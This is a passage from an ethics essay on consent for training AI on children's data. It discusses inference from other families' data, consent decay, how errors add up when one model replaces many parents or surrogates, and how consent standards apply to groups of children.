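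A company can learn about a child even if consent is refused at the start. In *Big Data's End Run around Anonymity and Consent* (2014), Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum explained that if a few people disclose something about themselves, an analyst can find which ordinary facts are associated with it, then use those facts to infer the same thing about people who didn't disclose it. They called this the "tyranny of the minority".

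Suppose 100,000 families let the tutoring company link their children's recordings to later diagnoses, and the company finds that a pattern of pauses often comes before a diagnosis of dyslexia. It can now check Ana for that pattern whenever she reads aloud in an ordinary lesson. Her parents never agreed to share a diagnosis, and she may not have one.

If 100,000 out of ten million families volunteer their children's data, the other 9.9 million could all refuse without much effect on what a company can infer about their children. The accuracy of a pattern depends mainly on the number of examples, and hardly at all on their share of the population. The proportion of volunteers who show some trait would normally be within about a third of a percentage point of the true figure for all ten million, provided the volunteers resemble everyone else. If they do not, the inferences about other children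 become less reliable, and a company may act on them anyway.

In the best-known case, the American retailer Target used an algorithm to spot pregnant customers from purchases such as unscented products, vitamins and cotton balls, and sent them advertisements for baby goods. As Pistilli and Trevelin retell it, a father complained about the advertisements his teenage daughter was getting, and later learned that she was pregnant. She had not told the shop. According to the original 2012 newspaper account, Target's analysts had found the pattern among women who had signed up for its baby registry.

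Target still needed the girl's shopping records before it could infer anything about her, and the tutoring company needs to hear Ana read. Keeping a child away from the service altogether therefore makes her fairly safe from this kind of inference. If her family wants the lessons, refusing to let the company train on her data does not protect her, but a rule could forbid the company to infer a diagnosis from the lessons, much as Adam's Law requires companies to stop chatbots from diagnosing children.

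Models can infer things about a child from other children's data, which is most damaging to the view that a child's refusal is a veto. Ana can still keep her own voice out of the training set, which matters if using it without asking would wrong her, but she can't control what the finished model can infer about her. Learning from other children's data also has benefits, since a girl whose parents refuse will still get a tutor that understands her better because other children's parents agreed.

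### Uses that nobody has described

Pistilli and Trevelin argue that a company asking to train a generative model, one that produces text, pictures or speech, cannot tell parents what they are agreeing to in the way a surgeon can describe an operation before they sign. They identify three difficulties.

*Scope.* Someone who gives voice samples for one purpose cannot foresee everything a synthetic version of that voice might be made to say. For example, an actor might record for audiobooks, but a model trained on those recordings could deliver hate speech or financial advice in the actor's voice.

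Consent happens once, but the data goes on influencing the model. Developers train the model further, and its output spreads online, where it can become training data for later models. Pistilli and Trevelin call the weakening link between the original agreement and these later uses "consent decay".

Consent is supposed to be an exercise of autonomy, but it can help build systems that later restrict the person who gave it. If people let lenders analyse their finances, the resulting model may sort them into a risk group that limits where they can borrow or live.

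The problem of scope is greatest for models that generate speech. But even a speech recogniser trained on children's voices could end up in a reading app or in a system that listens to school corridors, and a parent could not know which. Permission limited to a named product and purpose would be much better, and companies can offer this if they are willing to ask again for the next product.

The legal scholar Bart Custers proposed in 2016 that consent should have an expiry date, and for a child the obvious dates are the birthdays when the law lets her decide more for herself. But expiry achieves little unless the company also replaces the model. The French data protection authority recommends that developers who still have their training data retrain periodically to honour requests for erasure or correction, unless the burden would be disproportionate. Pistilli and Trevelin doubt that this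 is practical because retraining often takes a lot of money and energy.

The worry about later autonomy seems more serious for a child, because somebody else gave permission. If Ana's mother agrees now, Ana's recordings may help to build software that screens job applicants by their speech when Ana is 25. However, one child's recordings barely change a model, so Ana would face the same screening if her mother refused and other parents agreed. The worry is therefore a reason to regulate hiring software, but only a weak reason for one family to refuse.

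Unknown future uses cause the most trouble for anyone trying to decide as the child would. To predict what Ana would say, her parents or a program need a specific question, and her values offer little guidance on "may we use this for whatever comes next?" An ethics board has a similar problem if it approves a model without approving its uses, but it can require a new application for later ones.

Some AI systems offer no single moment when someone could consent or refuse. Sandor Szabo, who runs a company in the field, argues in *AI, identity and the limits of consent* that recommendation and personalisation systems shape what children value through daily repetition, long before they can understand or resist it. Szabo calls this "pre-consent harm". The article is an opinion piece and does not measure the harm, but its point about timing is sound. If Ana's tutor praised speed over understanding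 every day for two years, no consent screen would have described it, and only the people who design or inspect the tutor could correct it.

### A million surrogates or one model

At the bedside, each patient has their own surrogate. Companies could replace many of these surrogates with one program, such as a preference predictor or an agent that answers consent requests in a standard way.

If a million surrogates each decided one case, and each had a 0.3 probability of making a mistake, independently of the others, the expected number of mistakes would be 1,000,000 × 0.3 = 300,000. Studies of relatives predicting adult patients' choices have found a similar error rate. The standard deviation, which measures how far the total typically strays from 300,000, would be √(1,000,000 × 0.3 × 0.7), or about 458. The total would therefore fall between 299,000 and 301,000 about 97% of the time.

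Now suppose one model decides every case the same way, so that it is either right about all of them or wrong about all of them, and the probability of a mistake is still 0.3. The expected number of mistakes is still 300,000, but the actual number will be either zero, with probability 0.7, or a million, with probability 0.3. The standard deviation is 1,000,000 × √(0.3 × 0.7), or about 458,000, a thousand times larger than if the mistakes were independent.

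Real cases lie between these extremes. Parents who read the same misleading screen tend to make the same mistake, while a model that takes each family's circumstances into account will not treat them all alike. Even a correlation of 0.01 between any two decisions raises the standard deviation to about 45,800, a hundred times the figure for independent surrogates.

A mistake that affects everyone is easier to find. An auditor who checked a few hundred of the model's decisions could notice it and have the company correct them all, but nobody would track down 300,000 scattered errors by parents. This favors a shared model for decisions people can undo, such as a default privacy setting. It doesn't help with training, because the partner may have built and sold its product by the time the auditor finds the mistake. The auditor also needs to know the right answers, and nobody knows what a nine-year-old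 will later prefer, so shared errors weaken the prediction view more than the other views.

Agents can also cause this problem in everyday tasks. An agent might treat a regional accent as a possible speech disorder and offer to book an assessment for every child who has that accent. Most parents may accept because the appointment is convenient. Healthy children would then fill the clinics' waiting lists, and a child who needs help would wait behind them. One overanxious parent could not cause this delay, but an agent making the same mistake with every family could.

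A legislature or regulator that makes a rule for every child is also a single decision-maker, with the same weakness. Differences between jurisdictions reduce the risk somewhat. California lets parents turn on a chatbot's memory and New York does not, so if one has made a mistake, the other has probably avoided it, and researchers can compare the results.

### Deciding for a group

The standards for individual patients change when someone applies them to a whole group of children, or tests them on a sample.

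| Standard | What remains of it for a group | Who would have to apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Best interests | An estimate of how a use affects children's welfare, on average and in each subgroup | A regulator or independent research body with access to the company's data |
| Substituted judgment | A survey of what people say when they are old enough to decide | Researchers whom the company does not choose |
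| Parental permission | A test of whether a sample of consenting parents understood the request | An auditor who reports to a regulator |
| Assent | Evidence of what children commonly object to, plus each child's right to opt out | Someone with no stake in the answer, such as a children's commissioner |
| Harm threshold and minimal risk | A limit on the risk to each child and on the number of children harmed | A legislature or regulator |

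The best-interests standard still largely makes sense for millions of children, because doctors already rely on averages when they choose a treatment. But it no longer draws on knowledge of the particular child, such as Ana's fear of missing football. A favourable average can also hide children who do badly. If an AI tutor helps most of ten million children but sets 2 per cent of them back, 200,000 children are worse off. An assessor would have to publish results for subgroups, such as children with speech disorders, and leave parents free to say that their child is an exception.

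Across millions of children, substituted judgment can only estimate what proportion would agree. If a survey found that 70 per cent of 18-year-olds who had used the tutor as children were content with the training, the other 30 per cent would represent three million people in a population of ten million. Ana's parents could not learn from the survey which group she will join. It could still serve as a warning, since a use that nearly a third of people later object to should not go ahead by default. A consent assembly could use the same figures when it sets conditions.

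Sampling suits parental permission fairly well because it tests the company's explanation without testing every parent. An auditor could telephone 400 randomly chosen parents who had agreed to request (b), ask them what they had agreed to, and estimate the share who understood, to within about five percentage points. If a regulator required that share to be at least 80 per cent, the company would have to rewrite its question, since only about 25 per cent would understand it under the assumptions used earlier.

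A sample of children cannot assent for the rest. Even if most children in a classroom say yes, the company must keep out the recordings of any child who objects. Surveying a sample can still give the company a reason to drop or change a use that many children find creepy.

Limits on harm are the easiest to apply, because whoever sets them doesn't have to know any particular child. But a risk that is minimal for each child can still harm many. If training on voices carried a one in 100,000 chance of serious harm, such as through a data breach, most parents could reasonably accept it for their own child. Among ten million children, about a hundred would probably suffer that harm. Regulators have to consider this total, even though individual parents don't, and should require the company to reduce the risk further and compensate any children who are harmed.

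Pistilli and Trevelin draw on the information ethicist Catherine Flick, who built on work by the philosophers Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill. Flick treats consent as waiving expectations that otherwise hold. A patient expects nobody to cut them, and waives that expectation for one surgeon and one operation. This account fits children's data well. If the company never reached Ana's mother, or she did not understand the question, she has waived nothing, and the expectation that a reading tutor uses recordings for reading lessons still applies. Somebody has to set and enforce those expectations for families who never answer.

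Competition regulators can sometimes act for all users at once. In 2019 Germany's competition authority found that Facebook had abused its dominant position by requiring people to let it collect their data from other services and websites if they wanted to use the network. Facebook appealed, and the case reached the European Union's highest court, which considered whether a competition authority may assess compliance with privacy law. The German authority did not ask whether individual users had read the terms, because those who had would still have had little choice but to accept.
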